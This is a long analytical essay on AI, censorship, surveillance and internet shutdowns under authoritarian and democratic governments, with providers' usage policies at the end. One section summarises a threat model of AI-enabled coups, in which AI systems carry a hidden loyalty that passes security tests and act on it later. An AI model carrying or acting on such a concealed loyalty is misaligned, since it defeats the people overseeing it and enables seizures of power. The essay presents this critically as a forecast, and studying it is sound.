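A government that controls the network can limit the views that reach both people and chatbots. Suppose a government's chatbot raises average agreement with its policy by 13 points, an equally good rival lowers it by 11, and the effects add up. The government gains two points if both are available and 13 if it blocks the rival, without improving its own chatbot. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, so a user who gets an evasive answer from a domestic model can't easily ask a foreign one. Domestic censorship also removes criticism from the text that future models learn from, while state media add praise.

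The effect of blocking a rival depends on how many people would have consulted it, and the best evidence suggests that many would not. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass the Great Firewall and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of the students with free access never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on foreign news sites. Some students also received temporary encouragement, including rewards for answering quizzes about foreign news. They began reading it, kept reading after the rewards stopped, and changed their opinions about China's politics and economy. Demand was therefore low partly because students did not know what the foreign press offered.

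This weakens the case that blocking multiplies persuasion on an ordinary day. If few people would read the opposition's side anyway, removing it changes little. Blocking matters more when something prompts people to look, as China's sudden ban on Instagram did in 2014.

Chatbots might change the result in either direction. Reading a foreign newspaper requires an interest in news, but a student who uses a foreign chatbot for homework may come across a frank account of 1989 without looking for one. A foreign chatbot could therefore threaten a censor more than a foreign newspaper does. A domestic chatbot that helps with homework just as well would remove the student's reason to use a foreign one. Iran, which censors heavily, left ChatGPT on its allowlist in January 2026, either because it judged the chatbot to be worth the risk or because it had not yet thought of it as a rival.

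## Does targeted control replace shutdowns?

A government has a financial reason to give up shutdowns if a targeted system costs less each year than the shutdowns it makes unnecessary. Leaving the network on also lets the state keep watching people, which is worth something to it. The system therefore pays for itself when

*C* < *A* × *R* + *V*

where *C* is its yearly cost, *A* the number of shutdown days it avoids in a year, *R* the loss that the rulers themselves bear for each day offline, and *V* the yearly value of the intelligence they keep.

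### The rule applied to Iran

Direct losses in 2026 were about $35 million a day. Assuming, as earlier, that a tenth of that is lost in tax, *R* is $3.5 million a day. Most Iranians were cut off for about 108 days, 20 of them during the January protests and 88 after the air strikes began. The known prices of filters and face-recognition systems are in the tens of millions of dollars but leave out most running costs, so the $100 million a year used here for *C* is an assumption.

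| Shutdown days avoided | Saving to the treasury | Saving to the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $17.5 million | $175 million |
| 20 (the January protests) | $70 million | $700 million |
| 108 (both shutdowns) | $378 million | $3.8 billion |

A ruler who cared about the whole country's losses would recover the $100 million by avoiding three days of shutdown. One who cared only about lost tax would need to avoid 29 days, so avoiding the January shutdown would not be enough unless the intelligence was worth another $30 million. Employing 5,000 extra police officers for a year at $500 a month each would cost the same amount, so a system that did their work would make up the difference.

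Halving the system's cost would lower the treasury's break-even point from 29 days to about 14. Counting the country's losses instead of the treasury's lowers it tenfold. But the result depends most on *A*. If the system avoids no shutdowns, the intelligence it gathers has to justify the whole cost. Iran already had elaborate filters when it cut the network in January. Most of the 108 days also fell in wartime, when better software for reading citizens' posts might not have changed the decision.

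The daily loss from local shutdowns is also uncertain. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023) estimates the short-term effects of Indian shutdowns by comparing places on either side of a shutdown's boundary. It notes that West's formula does not measure actual local losses, and it puts India's digital economy at about 22 percent of GDP in 2019, almost four times the share West used.

The rule covers only the decision to buy. Once a government has paid for the system, it has reason to cut the network on a given day if

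*B* > *R* + *v*

where *B* is what it gains that day by disrupting protesters or hiding its own violence, and *v* is the intelligence it loses that day. AI that reads posts raises *v*, which favours leaving the network on. An allowlist lowers *R* by keeping approved businesses online, which favours cutting it. Face recognition may make little difference to either, because street cameras with their own connection still work when protesters' phones don't. A government that buys all three could end up ordering more shutdowns or fewer.

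### Internet access and killings in Syria

The most detailed evidence on how a government chooses between targeted control and shutdowns comes from Syria's civil war. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, compared internet access in different parts of the country with how the government killed people there. The theory is that a government can use online surveillance to find particular opponents, especially in areas it does not fully control. Cutting access makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but it also leaves the government with less information about whom to target, so its violence becomes less selective.

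To test this, Gohdes needed to know how people had died as well as how many. Researchers built a database of state violence from 2011 to 2015, and coders marked a sample of the killings as targeted or indiscriminate. Shooting a man taken from his home would be targeted, for example, and shelling that killed a family would be indiscriminate. Gohdes trained a text classifier on the sample and used it to sort the rest. The version in the later book, *Repression in the Digital Age* (2023), covers more than 65,000 killings, according to Dabbagh's (2025) review in *Ethics & International Affairs*.

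The government's killings were more often targeted, and less often indiscriminate, where it left the internet on than where it slowed or cut the connection. Gohdes also reports, in a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief, that online surveillance mattered less where the government had people on the ground to gather intelligence. This supports the theory, because a state with plenty of informers has less need to monitor people online.

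The Syrian government used both shutdowns and targeted control in the same war, so having one did not make it give up the other. Leaving the network on did not make the government less violent. It had commercial spyware and a group of loyal hackers, and it detained people to get their passwords. But the study covers a period before language models, so it can't show whether the government would have cut the network less often if reading messages had taken less work.

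The study also covers only one war, and the association it finds might have another cause. An army planning to shell a town might first cut the town's internet to disrupt the defenders. The shelling would be indiscriminate however much the army knew about the residents. This is a serious possibility because Gohdes found that large disruptions coincided with military offensives.

Blackouts also make deaths harder to record, so if the number of recorded killings rises anyway, the true rise is probably larger. The effect on the mix of killings is harder to judge, because fewer people may witness an arrest than a shelling. Suppose government forces kill 100 people in targeted killings and 100 in indiscriminate ones. If a blackout hides half of the targeted killings and a tenth of the indiscriminate ones, the targeted share of recorded deaths falls from 50 percent to 36 percent, although the violence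 has not changed. Marc Lynch, who reviewed the book in the newsletter abuaardvark, notes that Gohdes had worked for years on methods of cross-checking reports of deaths in Syria. Such methods reduce this problem, but they depend on someone having recorded enough detail to classify a death.

The book also examines Iran's November 2019 shutdown, during which security forces killed large numbers of protesters. Gohdes argues that the blackout was meant to hide the violence and to frighten witnesses into keeping quiet even after the internet returned. She also finds that, across countries, nationwide disruptions are associated with more state repression. Tanzania's October 2025 blackout fits this pattern. The activist Maria Sarungi, quoted in Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, says the authorities shot and killed thousands of people during it.

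Dabbagh questions whether shutdowns enable violence or merely accompany crises that are already getting worse. In parts of Iran, violence reportedly increased before the national shutdown was complete. Dabbagh also notes that Iranian elites and state institutions kept internet access in 2019, while protesters had to use domestic messaging apps without end-to-end encryption. If so, the government could still read many messages after cutting off the global internet, and it lost less intelligence than Gohdes's theory assumes.

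### Do shutdowns reduce protest?

A shutdown is less useful to a ruler if people protest anyway. Egypt's shutdown in 2011 is the best-known example of one that may have backfired. In *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, Hassanpour (2017) compares the first day of protest, 25 January, with the first day of the blackout, 28 January. Protesters in Cairo had mostly stayed around Tahrir Square before the 28th, but that day they gathered all over the city. An observer from Human Rights Watch said there were "too many protests in too many places". By six in the evening the protesters had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army.

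Hassanpour explains this with a model in which people join a protest once enough of the people they know have joined. Suppose a woman will join if 30 percent of her contacts are protesting. Online she follows 20 people, two of whom are protesting, so she stays at home. When the network goes down, she hears from only five neighbours. If the two protesters are among them, the share is 40 percent and she joins. But if none of her neighbours is protesting, the blackout makes her less likely to join, so the model can predict either more protest or less.

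Slee (2011), who read an early draft, found the account of eight separate protests in Cairo plausible but not conclusive. The demonstrations that organisers had already planned for that day might have spread across the city even if the phones had kept working.

*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) found that shutdowns in India were much more strongly associated with increases in violent protest than in peaceful protest. Shutdowns sometimes disrupted peaceful protest, but very inconsistently. Cutting communications may push people from marching to rioting, which takes less coordination than a march with a route, a time and people to keep order. Officials also tend to cut the internet where they already expect riots, which could explain part of the association with violence.

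Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020), in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, looked at African countries that restricted the internet or social media between January 2017 and May 2019. The study found no strong or immediate effect on protests in either direction. Protests that had already been going on for some time usually continued or grew. For example, Ethiopia blocked social media in December 2017, and one of the two days with the most simultaneous peaceful demonstrations fell in the middle of the block.

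In Sudan the government restricted social media for 68 days from December 2018. Facebook's share of social media page views fell from an average of 56 percent to under 10 percent in January, but the protests continued. The Sudanese Professionals Association, a group of 17 unions that had organised campaigns long before the block, coordinated some of the protests. The army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April. Rydzak and colleagues did not try to prove cause and effect. They chose countries where people were already protesting, so their cases reveal little about protests that a shutdown may have prevented.

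In *Pulling the rug out from under the feet*, Schwarz and Paula studied full shutdowns in Africa from 2016 to 2023. Ongoing protests changed little during shutdowns, but protests began in fewer new places. Organisers in a city that has been protesting for weeks already know one another, while those in a city where protests have not started may still need the internet to find each other. This does not necessarily contradict Hassanpour, because protest could spread through the districts of a capital while reaching fewer other cities.

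Myanmar provides better evidence of cause and effect, and it bears directly on whether surveillance can replace a shutdown. Six weeks after the coup of February 2021, the military ordered operators to block mobile data nationwide. Fertig's *Technology of liberation or control* maps mobile coverage and compares townships where many people were connected with those where few were. If the shutdown reduced protest, protest should have fallen more in the well-connected townships.

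Protests fell by about 25 percent overall, and daily Facebook posts fell by more than half. For every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, the shutdown reduced protests by a further 8 to 9 percent. It had no similar effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians.

The military then expanded its online surveillance and arrested growing numbers of people for political posts. Political content became a smaller share of what people wrote on Facebook. When the military imposed further shutdowns, Facebook use again fell most in well-connected areas, but Fertig found no significant effect on protests. This may be because surveillance had already stopped people from organising on Facebook, so a shutdown had little left to disrupt.

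This is the most direct evidence for substitution, though it concerns the effects of the two tools rather than the military's choices. The military kept ordering shutdowns after these had apparently stopped reducing protest. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't rule out an effect, and a year of arrests and killings could have reduced street protest even without online surveillance. IPA's *Technology of Liberation or Control*, a summary from the research group that supported the study's early stages, adds that internet access was associated with more political violence and more military control in the long run.

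Comparisons between countries are less exact. In *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests*, Ruohonen (2021) found that shutdowns and government monitoring of social media both tend to go with fewer protests. A ruler who believes that both reduce protest could replace one with the other, but using both might work better than using either alone.

### What governments have done

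China offers the best evidence that targeted control can replace shutdowns. In July 2009, after deadly ethnic riots in Ürümqi, the government cut off internet access in most of the surrounding region of Xinjiang for about ten months. In November 2022, a fire in an apartment building in the same city killed at least ten people, and many Chinese people blamed Covid restrictions for trapping the victims. Crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities held up blank sheets of paper in what became known as the white-paper protests. This time the government did not impose a comparable shutdown. Instead, censors removed posts, and police searched people's phones for VPNs and foreign apps and traced some of the protesters.

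China's controls did not prevent the protests, even though police had face recognition and phone numbers were tied to real names. Within weeks, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions, partly because the virus was spreading anyway. The protests suggest that a state with strong targeted controls can get through a national protest without a blackout, but they don't show that such controls stop people from protesting. PRIO adds that social stability is still a leading concern in internal party directives.

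The comparison with 2009 has a weakness, because the government might have left the network on in 2022 even with the technology it had in 2009. The 2022 vigils mostly faded within days and were easier to handle than the 2009 riots, which killed nearly 200 people. China also blocks most large foreign platforms permanently, so it has less need for the temporary blocks that add to other countries' totals.

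India's falling shutdown count could be an early sign of the same change, but in July 2026 the authorities in Delhi used a shutdown and surveillance together. Students led by the satirical Cockroach Janta Party were protesting about leaked exam papers. *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns and Pervasive Surveillance* (Sinha, 2026) reports that the authorities suspended mobile data and used jammers around the protest sites, while police filmed the crowd for face recognition. Some protesters switched to apps that pass messages directly between phones by Bluetooth.

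Cutting off the protesters' internet access in Delhi did not stop the police from collecting images of their faces. Rules issued in 2024 call for suspensions to cover "defined geographic areas", and Sinha says officials now suspend access in very small areas. If officials elsewhere in India are doing the same, shutdowns may be affecting fewer people even where just as many are ordered. Trackers may also miss the smallest shutdowns. Sinha is a digital rights advocate who followed the protests from abroad, and some of the claims about filming come from a court petition that the government disputes.

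Iran and Russia also imposed long shutdowns in 2026, even though both run extensive surveillance and can leave chosen services working. Russia usually cites drone attacks as its reason, and software that recognises faces or scans messages cannot stop those.

Myanmar has had Geedge's filtering system since 2023 and still had more shutdowns than any other country in 2025. On Gohdes's theory, the military should value online surveillance most in areas it doesn't control, but it also has the most reason to disrupt its enemies there. Gohdes notes that a shutdown can interfere with an opponent's weapons as well as its communications. During an air campaign, the military may care more about that disruption than about reading a village's messages.

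Some shutdowns have little to do with dissent. The Internet Society counts 140 in Iraq between 2018 and 2025, many of them during school exams, and says their use has grown despite a lack of evidence that they work. Better surveillance of activists would not replace these shutdowns.

### Different tools at different stages

These cases fit another reading, in which governments use targeted control and shutdowns at different stages of the same crisis. As Lynch describes Gohdes's argument, a government lets people talk online while it can learn from them, then cuts the network when protests grow too large to manage.

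The value of surveillance also depends on how many people the police can act against. If software identifies 300 organisers and the police can detain 500 people a day, they can act on every name. If 200,000 people are in the streets and the software identifies 10,000 of them, the police can't use most of the names that day. The state then loses less useful intelligence by imposing a blackout, and has more to gain from disrupting the crowd. After the crisis, the police have time to work through the footage and phone records, and the state again has a reason to keep people online.

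On this reading, AI could prevent some shutdowns by helping police break up small movements early, without changing what a government does in a major crisis. AI could also make a blackout more attractive if officials expect to identify protesters from video afterwards. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) found in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that digital repression lowers the risk of protest and is associated with violent repression. This supports the idea that rulers combine methods of repression, but the study does not compare AI with shutdowns.

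The theory of stages is easy to fit to events afterwards. If a government leaves the network on, a researcher can say the crisis was at an early stage, and if it cuts the network, that the crisis had become too large. To test the theory, researchers have to define the stages in advance, for example by the number of cities with protests.

### The test that would settle it

The most useful study would follow many countries month by month, recording when each government acquired AI for surveillance or censorship and how many hours its people then spent offline. A simple version would estimate

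*S* = *a* × *AI* + *b* × *U* + *c* × (*AI* × *U*) + country effects + month effects

where *S* is hours offline per person, *AI* is 1 once a government has a working system and 0 before, and *U* is the number of cities with protests. Country effects allow for lasting differences between, say, Norway and Iran, and month effects for changes that happen everywhere at once. The effect of having AI at a given level of unrest is then *a* + *cU*.

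This sum should be negative in protests of any size if AI replaces shutdowns, and positive if the two are complements. The theory of stages predicts a negative *a* and a positive *c* big enough to outweigh it in a large crisis, so that AI reduces shutdowns only while protests are small. With *a* = −2 and *c* = 0.5, for example, AI would reduce the time people spent offline when fewer than four cities were protesting and increase it when more than four were.

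Unrest is the main confounder because it leads governments both to buy surveillance AI and to shut down the network. A simple comparison could therefore make the purchases appear to cause shutdowns. But if AI reduces shutdowns by preventing protests, comparing only months with equal unrest would hide that effect. Researchers should report results with and without adjusting for unrest.

Other changes often coincide with the adoption of AI. A government may take over the international gateway in the same year, which makes shutdowns easier to order, or buy a product such as Geedge's that can both filter traffic and impose blackouts. Wars increase spending on both surveillance and shutdowns. More people also come online each year, and shutdown trackers get better at detecting cuts.

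Events outside a government's control would help separate these causes. When sanctions force a supplier to leave, as happened to Sandvine in Pakistan, the government may lose capability for reasons unrelated to local protests. If shutdowns then rose until a replacement was working and fell afterward, that would be evidence that targeted control replaces shutdowns. Another check, used in *AI-tocracy*, is to compare police purchases of AI with purchases by hospitals and schools. If both predicted shutdowns equally well, the cause would probably be something other than surveillance.

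The existing data are not good enough for a convincing test of whether targeted control replaces shutdowns. The list of surveillance AI exports compiled by Beraja and colleagues ends in 2021, and the audited Pulse data on shutdowns begin in 2019, so they overlap for just three years, before language models were widely available. The export list also omits systems that governments built at home, which make up most of what China, Iran and Russia use.

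No published study appears to have run this test. *Repression or Progression*, an honours thesis at Emory University, examines AI and political repression in general. The closest published work, Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, studies technology transfers from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. It compares each recipient with countries that had no transfer, weighted to match the recipient's earlier record, on digital surveillance, shutdowns, filtering and arrests for online content.

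Huawei transfers led to more digital repression, including shutdowns, in autocracies but not in democracies. Shutdowns rose along with surveillance, which suggests that governments use the two together rather than replacing one with the other. But Huawei also sells ordinary network equipment, which brings more people online and can make the network easier to control from one place. Either effect could have increased shutdowns, even if the AI in those transfers made no difference.

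## Who gains power when control needs fewer people

AI may make a government harder to resist, even if it orders as many shutdowns as before, because it needs fewer people to carry out its orders. East Germany's secret police had 91,000 employees, and a single Chinese website might have had up to 1,000 censors. Any of them could warn a target, ignore a report or leak a file. Soldiers could also refuse to attack a crowd. On 9 October 1989, the police and troops waiting for about 70,000 marchers in Leipzig let them pass.

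Rulers need other people to carry out repression, so they have to avoid orders that too many of those people would refuse. One argument is that AI weakens this check because it can now do part of their work. A state that owns the international internet gateway also no longer needs private operators to obey. According to this argument, rulers can therefore give orders that would once have failed.

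Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* lists loyalty as well as cost among AI's advantages for autocrats. Rulers can't be sure that the people carrying out their orders want the same thing they do, which economists call a principal-agent problem. A police officer may take bribes or have a cousin in the crowd, risks that don't arise with software. Molly Roberts, a scholar of Chinese censorship, told Truex something similar, though she expects activists to adapt. Truex also quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who writes that autocracies are limited by "the need to have humans carry out their orders".

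The number of people involved matters less than how easily a ruler can replace them. A website can hire 50 more censors if 50 of its 1,000 quit. Phone companies are harder to replace. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing to cut the network. The chance that all five obey is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If all traffic passes through one state company, as it might in Kyrgyzstan, and that company is equally likely to refuse, the chance that it obeys is 90 percent. The real difference is probably smaller, because companies watch what the others do. The law in many countries also leaves them little choice, as Vodafone said of Egypt in 2011.

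### Coups by very small groups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a stronger claim in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a handful of people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The plotters in an ordinary coup need soldiers and officials to join them or stand aside. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways round this:

- A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that one leader.
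- The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass security tests and act on it only after an army had come to rely on them.
- A few insiders could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

AI systems secretly trained to serve a particular person or group would threaten rulers as well as citizens, because a president who replaced soldiers with machines would have to trust whoever had trained the machines.

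The argument is a forecast. It depends on AI that can do most of the work of a government or an army better than people can, and in places on machines that can use force without people. Nobody has yet used such technology to carry out a coup. Current censorship and surveillance systems can help a ruler find opponents, but they can't physically seize government buildings.

Amodei has a related worry about autonomous weapons and strategic decisions made by AI. According to The Decoder, the main concern is too few "fingers on the button". Some critics think Anthropic exaggerates such dangers to hold back its rivals, but a legislature can ask how many people must agree before a weapon fires even if it doesn't trust an AI company.

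### Which jobs still need people

| Job | What software can do now | Who can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reading posts and messages | Most of the first sorting | Reviewers of difficult cases, engineers |
| Naming a stranger in a crowd | Search a register of photographs | The officer who acts on the match |
| Filtering or cutting the network | Apply rules that someone has entered | Operators and gateway staff |
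| Fining people or blocking bank accounts | Impose the penalty automatically | Banks, courts, database managers |
| Arresting and guarding people | Suggest whom to hold | Police and guards |
| Clearing a street by force | Help find targets | Soldiers and their commanders |

The Moscow metro introduced Sfera, a system that lets passengers pay by face recognition. Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. People who had protested before also reported arrests ahead of big public holidays, when no protest had begun. Police could use the software to find people, but officers still had to make every arrest.

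They did make the arrests, which weakens the argument that refusal is an important check. Mass detention in Xinjiang also weakens it, because the state found enough guards and police to carry it out. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform there combines records on the Uyghur population. Investigators found that it used simple fixed rules to select people for detention, although the cameras feeding it used advanced image recognition.

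AI can also weaken a person's power to refuse without removing that person. The Israeli military has used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and it says that analysts check the targets against international law and its own rules. According to investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts spent only 20 seconds checking that each target was male. An analyst working at that pace could still reject a target but would hardly have time to find a reason to. In an eight-hour shift, the analyst could approve 1,440 names, and at the reported error rate of 10 percent, about 144 of them would be wrong.

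Rulers still depend on force in a large crisis. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* notes that Iran's cameras for spotting women without headscarves didn't prevent the mass protests of January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Foreign fighters presumably have fewer ties to the protesters than local conscripts do, so using them is another way, besides AI, for rulers to avoid relying on reluctant soldiers.

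Governments that never had enough people to enforce control may gain the most. PRIO argues that AI has not given established autocracies total control, but that buying ready-made systems offers aspiring autocrats a shortcut. A government without a network of informers doesn't have to recruit one and risk people refusing.

### Bangladesh in 2024

Bangladesh shows how much can depend on the people with guns. In July 2024, as student protests over quotas for government jobs spread, Sheikh Hasina's government, which had a central agency for intercepting communications, cut off the internet nationwide. Security forces shot protesters, and the UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died in that summer's unrest.

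The protests grew into a demand for Hasina's resignation. On the night of 4 August, the army chief and his generals decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, two officers told Reuters. Hasina fled to India the next day, 18 days after the nationwide shutdown began.

Hasina's government could shut down the network with a few orders to a few companies, but it couldn't quickly replace an army. If Davidson and colleagues are right about machines that obey one leader, a future government in the same position might not have to rely on soldiers who can refuse orders. The Bangladesh case doesn't show how often soldiers refuse, and in Iran 17 months later, the security forces kept shooting.

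### Rulers misled by their own systems

Another reply is that AI may damage the judgement of rulers who rely on it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can weaken autocracies by reinforcing "their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). Officials send in figures that help their careers, and frightened citizens hide what they think. A model trained on this data gives the ruler a false picture, which shapes the next round of orders and reports. Democracies have biased models too, but their journalists, courts and opposition parties are freer to point out the mistakes.

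Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and pointed to Yang's research on Weibo posts as better evidence. That research shows that self-censorship makes a censor's model less accurate, but it doesn't test whether rulers who use AI make worse decisions.

A 2022 case from Henan province supports part of the argument. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person in China a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could stop someone from travelling. When rural banks froze people's savings, local officials turned depositors' codes red to keep them from protesting. The Communist Party's disciplinary commission in Zhengzhou later punished five officials over the red codes, which affected 1,317 depositors. The false codes would have led anyone in Beijing who relied on the health data to believe there was an outbreak.

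The case also supports the argument about cooperation. A few officials with access to a database stopped more than a thousand people from travelling, which would once have required police at stations and on roads. Their superiors punished them only after a public outcry.

A misinformed ruler can still be as powerful as a well-informed one. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose. He then chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes a disastrous decision more likely, and nobody who knows better can prevent it. If AI replaced some of those subordinates, it might give the ruler competent help without the risk of betrayal. Replacing them could also remove the last people able to tell him he was wrong. Bad information may shorten a ruler's time in office, but his mistakes harm other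 people in the meantime.

### Suppliers and administrators

Some of the power that AI takes from censors and informers may go to the companies that supply it. According to *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), the United States and China hold 90 percent of the world's computing power, so most other governments depend on foreign chips, models or engineers. This dependence began before language models. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (Feldstein, 2019) describes a Malaysian security force equipping its officers with face recognition from the Chinese company Yitu, and Zimbabwe reportedly signing a deal with another Chinese firm, CloudWalk, for a national image database.

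Unlike a local employee, a foreign supplier can refuse to help a ruler without risking arrest. Sandvine did so when it left Pakistan under US pressure, but Geedge soon replaced it. Open-weight models also reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. A state that relies on a foreign company may give another government control, which isn't much of a safeguard for the state's own citizens.

Inside the country, a smaller number of technicians become more important. Suppose a ministry replaces 10,000 readers with 20 engineers. Each reader could take only one ten-thousandth of the material, but an engineer with full access can take all of it or switch the system off. The Geedge leak shows how much can get out at once. A ruler can reduce this risk by paying the engineers well or by dividing access so that no one person can do much damage. Twenty people are also much easier to watch than 10,000, so I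 expect most rulers to consider the change worthwhile.

### The same questions for a democracy

In a democracy, more people should be able to stop the government from misusing surveillance. How well they can do so depends on who can order the surveillance, who must be told about it, and who can refuse. The United States provides a recent test. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began a large crackdown in 2025, and volunteers followed and filmed its agents.

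Without a judge's approval, DHS can issue an administrative subpoena demanding the name behind a social media account. Officials once used these subpoenas sparingly, mainly to identify people behind accounts engaged in serious crimes such as child trafficking (Frenkel and Isaac, 2026). A man in California who tracked ICE activity on Instagram has since faced one. In November 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union sued over allegations that the administration had also used grand jury subpoenas to identify anonymous critics of ICE (Common Dreams, *ACLU Sues Over Secretive Trump Administration Effort to 'Unmask' Online ICE Critics*, 2026).

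AI and merged databases let agents identify people with less help from others. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that his department had used face recognition on people gathered outside an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the site of protests and some violent clashes. *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026) reports that the department has also paid the software company Palantir more than $113 million to build profiles of individuals from sources such as tax records and Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Those records used to be separate, so an official who wanted them presumably had to ask several agencies, any of which might have objected.

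People often don't learn that the government holds a record on them. The clearest official account of ICE's records on protesters is a letter that its acting director, Todd Lyons, sent to members of Congress in April 2026. *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that Lyons denied keeping a database of protesters. But he acknowledged in the letter that ICE collects biographic and biometric information on people it suspects of breaking the law at protests, and keeps records of encounters even when nobody is arrested. A civil liberties lawyer pointed out that the letter doesn't rule out storing this information in other databases. The Intercept (2026) and the free-speech group FIRE have sued to obtain records.

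A couple in Maine learned by chance that they might be in the files. In January, Xenia Pantos stopped for a few minutes to watch federal agents. Hours later, by the couple's account, a man who said he was from DHS phoned Pantos's spouse and warned that people who watched agents were going on a domestic terrorist watch list. When the couple drove back from Canada in Pantos's car in March, a border officer asked about the spouse's car, which Pantos had been driving in January. DHS declined to comment on their account and denies running a database of domestic terrorists. Pantos has been too frightened to observe agents again.

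Several people can still refuse, and some have. Courts have dismissed many of the criminal cases against activists, and others have ended in acquittal. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* describes a man who challenged a subpoena issued after he emailed an ICE lawyer. DHS withdrew it, and his lawyers said this was the fifth such action they knew of. Withdrawing a subpoena protects one person, but it also lets DHS avoid a ruling that might restrict later subpoenas.

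Resistance through the courts also comes late. Michael Khalili, who observed ICE in Minneapolis, lost his place in a fast-track border programme the day after a tense exchange with officers, and got it back only after a journalist asked about it. He later stopped observing because of the risk and his family's worries. He is now a plaintiff in a suit by the campaign group Common Cause that asks a judge to bar federal agencies from retaliating against observers, as NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) describes. Three other observers and a privacy group filed a similar suit in July, according to Kansas Press Association's *Lawsuit alleges Homeland Security targeted people observing, protesting immigration agents* (2026). DHS says it respects people's right to observe and acts only when they obstruct its officers. The lawsuits' claims are allegations,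 unlike the Lyons letter and Mullin's testimony, which are official admissions.

A system that involves many people may still have nobody who can stop it. Sania and colleagues describe the American company Flock Safety, whose licence-plate cameras serve police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations in more than 6,000 cities. Police must record a reason for each search, but their reasons are often too vague to audit, and the company can't detect misuse. Responsibility is spread so widely that nobody has a clear duty to refuse.

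By contrast, Amsterdam officials dropped a system for detecting welfare fraud after tests showed it was biased and performed worse than the existing method. It was the only one of the six systems in the study that officials formally dismantled. Sania and colleagues did not examine which features of a system prevent abuse, so their comparison can't show whether democracies are generally better at preventing it. The Amsterdam case does suggest that officials find it easier to reject a system when they have test results to support the decision.

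### Signs that power is concentrating

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation, such as saving money, so a change in several at once is more worrying than a change in one.

- Fewer people have to agree before the state cuts the network. The law usually names them, as Russia's new law names the FSB.
- Fewer companies carry international traffic. Outsiders can often see this in routing data.
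- Human reviewers approve nearly everything the software proposes, and spend only seconds on each case.
- Fines, account blocks or travel bans take effect before any person has approved them, and there is no appeal outside the agency that imposed them.
- Police can search another department's records without asking it. Data-sharing agreements and procurement contracts may reveal this.
- Companies and courts reject fewer demands for data, even though the number of demands is rising.
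- One administrator can change the rules or delete the logs without a second person's approval.
- The armed forces or police buy weapons that can fire without a human decision, or put them under a unit that answers only to the leader. This would matter most in a crisis like Bangladesh's, where the generals' refusal to let their troops shoot decided the outcome.

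## What model providers can do

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers receives every request and can refuse it, whereas a company that sells cameras has little say in how the police use them. The AI provider is therefore one more party whose cooperation a government may need. But its refusal is less of an obstacle than a phone operator's, because a government needs every operator to obey in order to shut down a network, but only one provider to agree in order to get a model. If five providers each had an independent 90 percent chance of refusing, there would be a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one would agree.

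### Who may be a customer

Providers can start by choosing whom they sell to. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require the company's prior approval for any use of its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. Its principles for such partnerships give priority to the United States and its allies, but allies don't qualify automatically, as OpenAI also considers the country's record on rights and oversight, and the particular use. OpenAI now also requires approval for services that pass on direct access to its models. Those services may be the only ones that know who the final user is.

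These checks work best when a ministry signs a contract in its own name. Much censorship and surveillance work goes through companies such as Geedge and GoLaxy, and Chinese platforms do most of the state's censoring themselves. A provider therefore has to find out who its customers sell to, because a small firm that sells "public opinion analysis" may work for both a supermarket chain and a police force.

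### What the policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is dated 12 November 2026, according to *Prohibition on privacy law violations* from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. OpenAI's current policy took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter. The Chinese company DeepSeek has general terms of use (DeepSeek, 2026) and separate terms for developers (DeepSeek, 2025).

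| | Surveillance | Censorship | Political influence | Exceptions for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans tracking people without consent, face recognition, predictive policing, and building tools for these | Bans finding content to censor for a government | Bans fake personas, hidden sponsors, false election claims and tools for deceptive campaigns | Contracts can adapt the limits for some government customers |
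| OpenAI | Bans unauthorised profiling, real-time biometric identification in public, and social scoring | No specific clause, but bans interfering with human rights | Bans political campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Approval case by case, under published principles |
| Google | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | No specific clause | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes, and passing off AI text as human | None for governments, but a general exception for public benefit |
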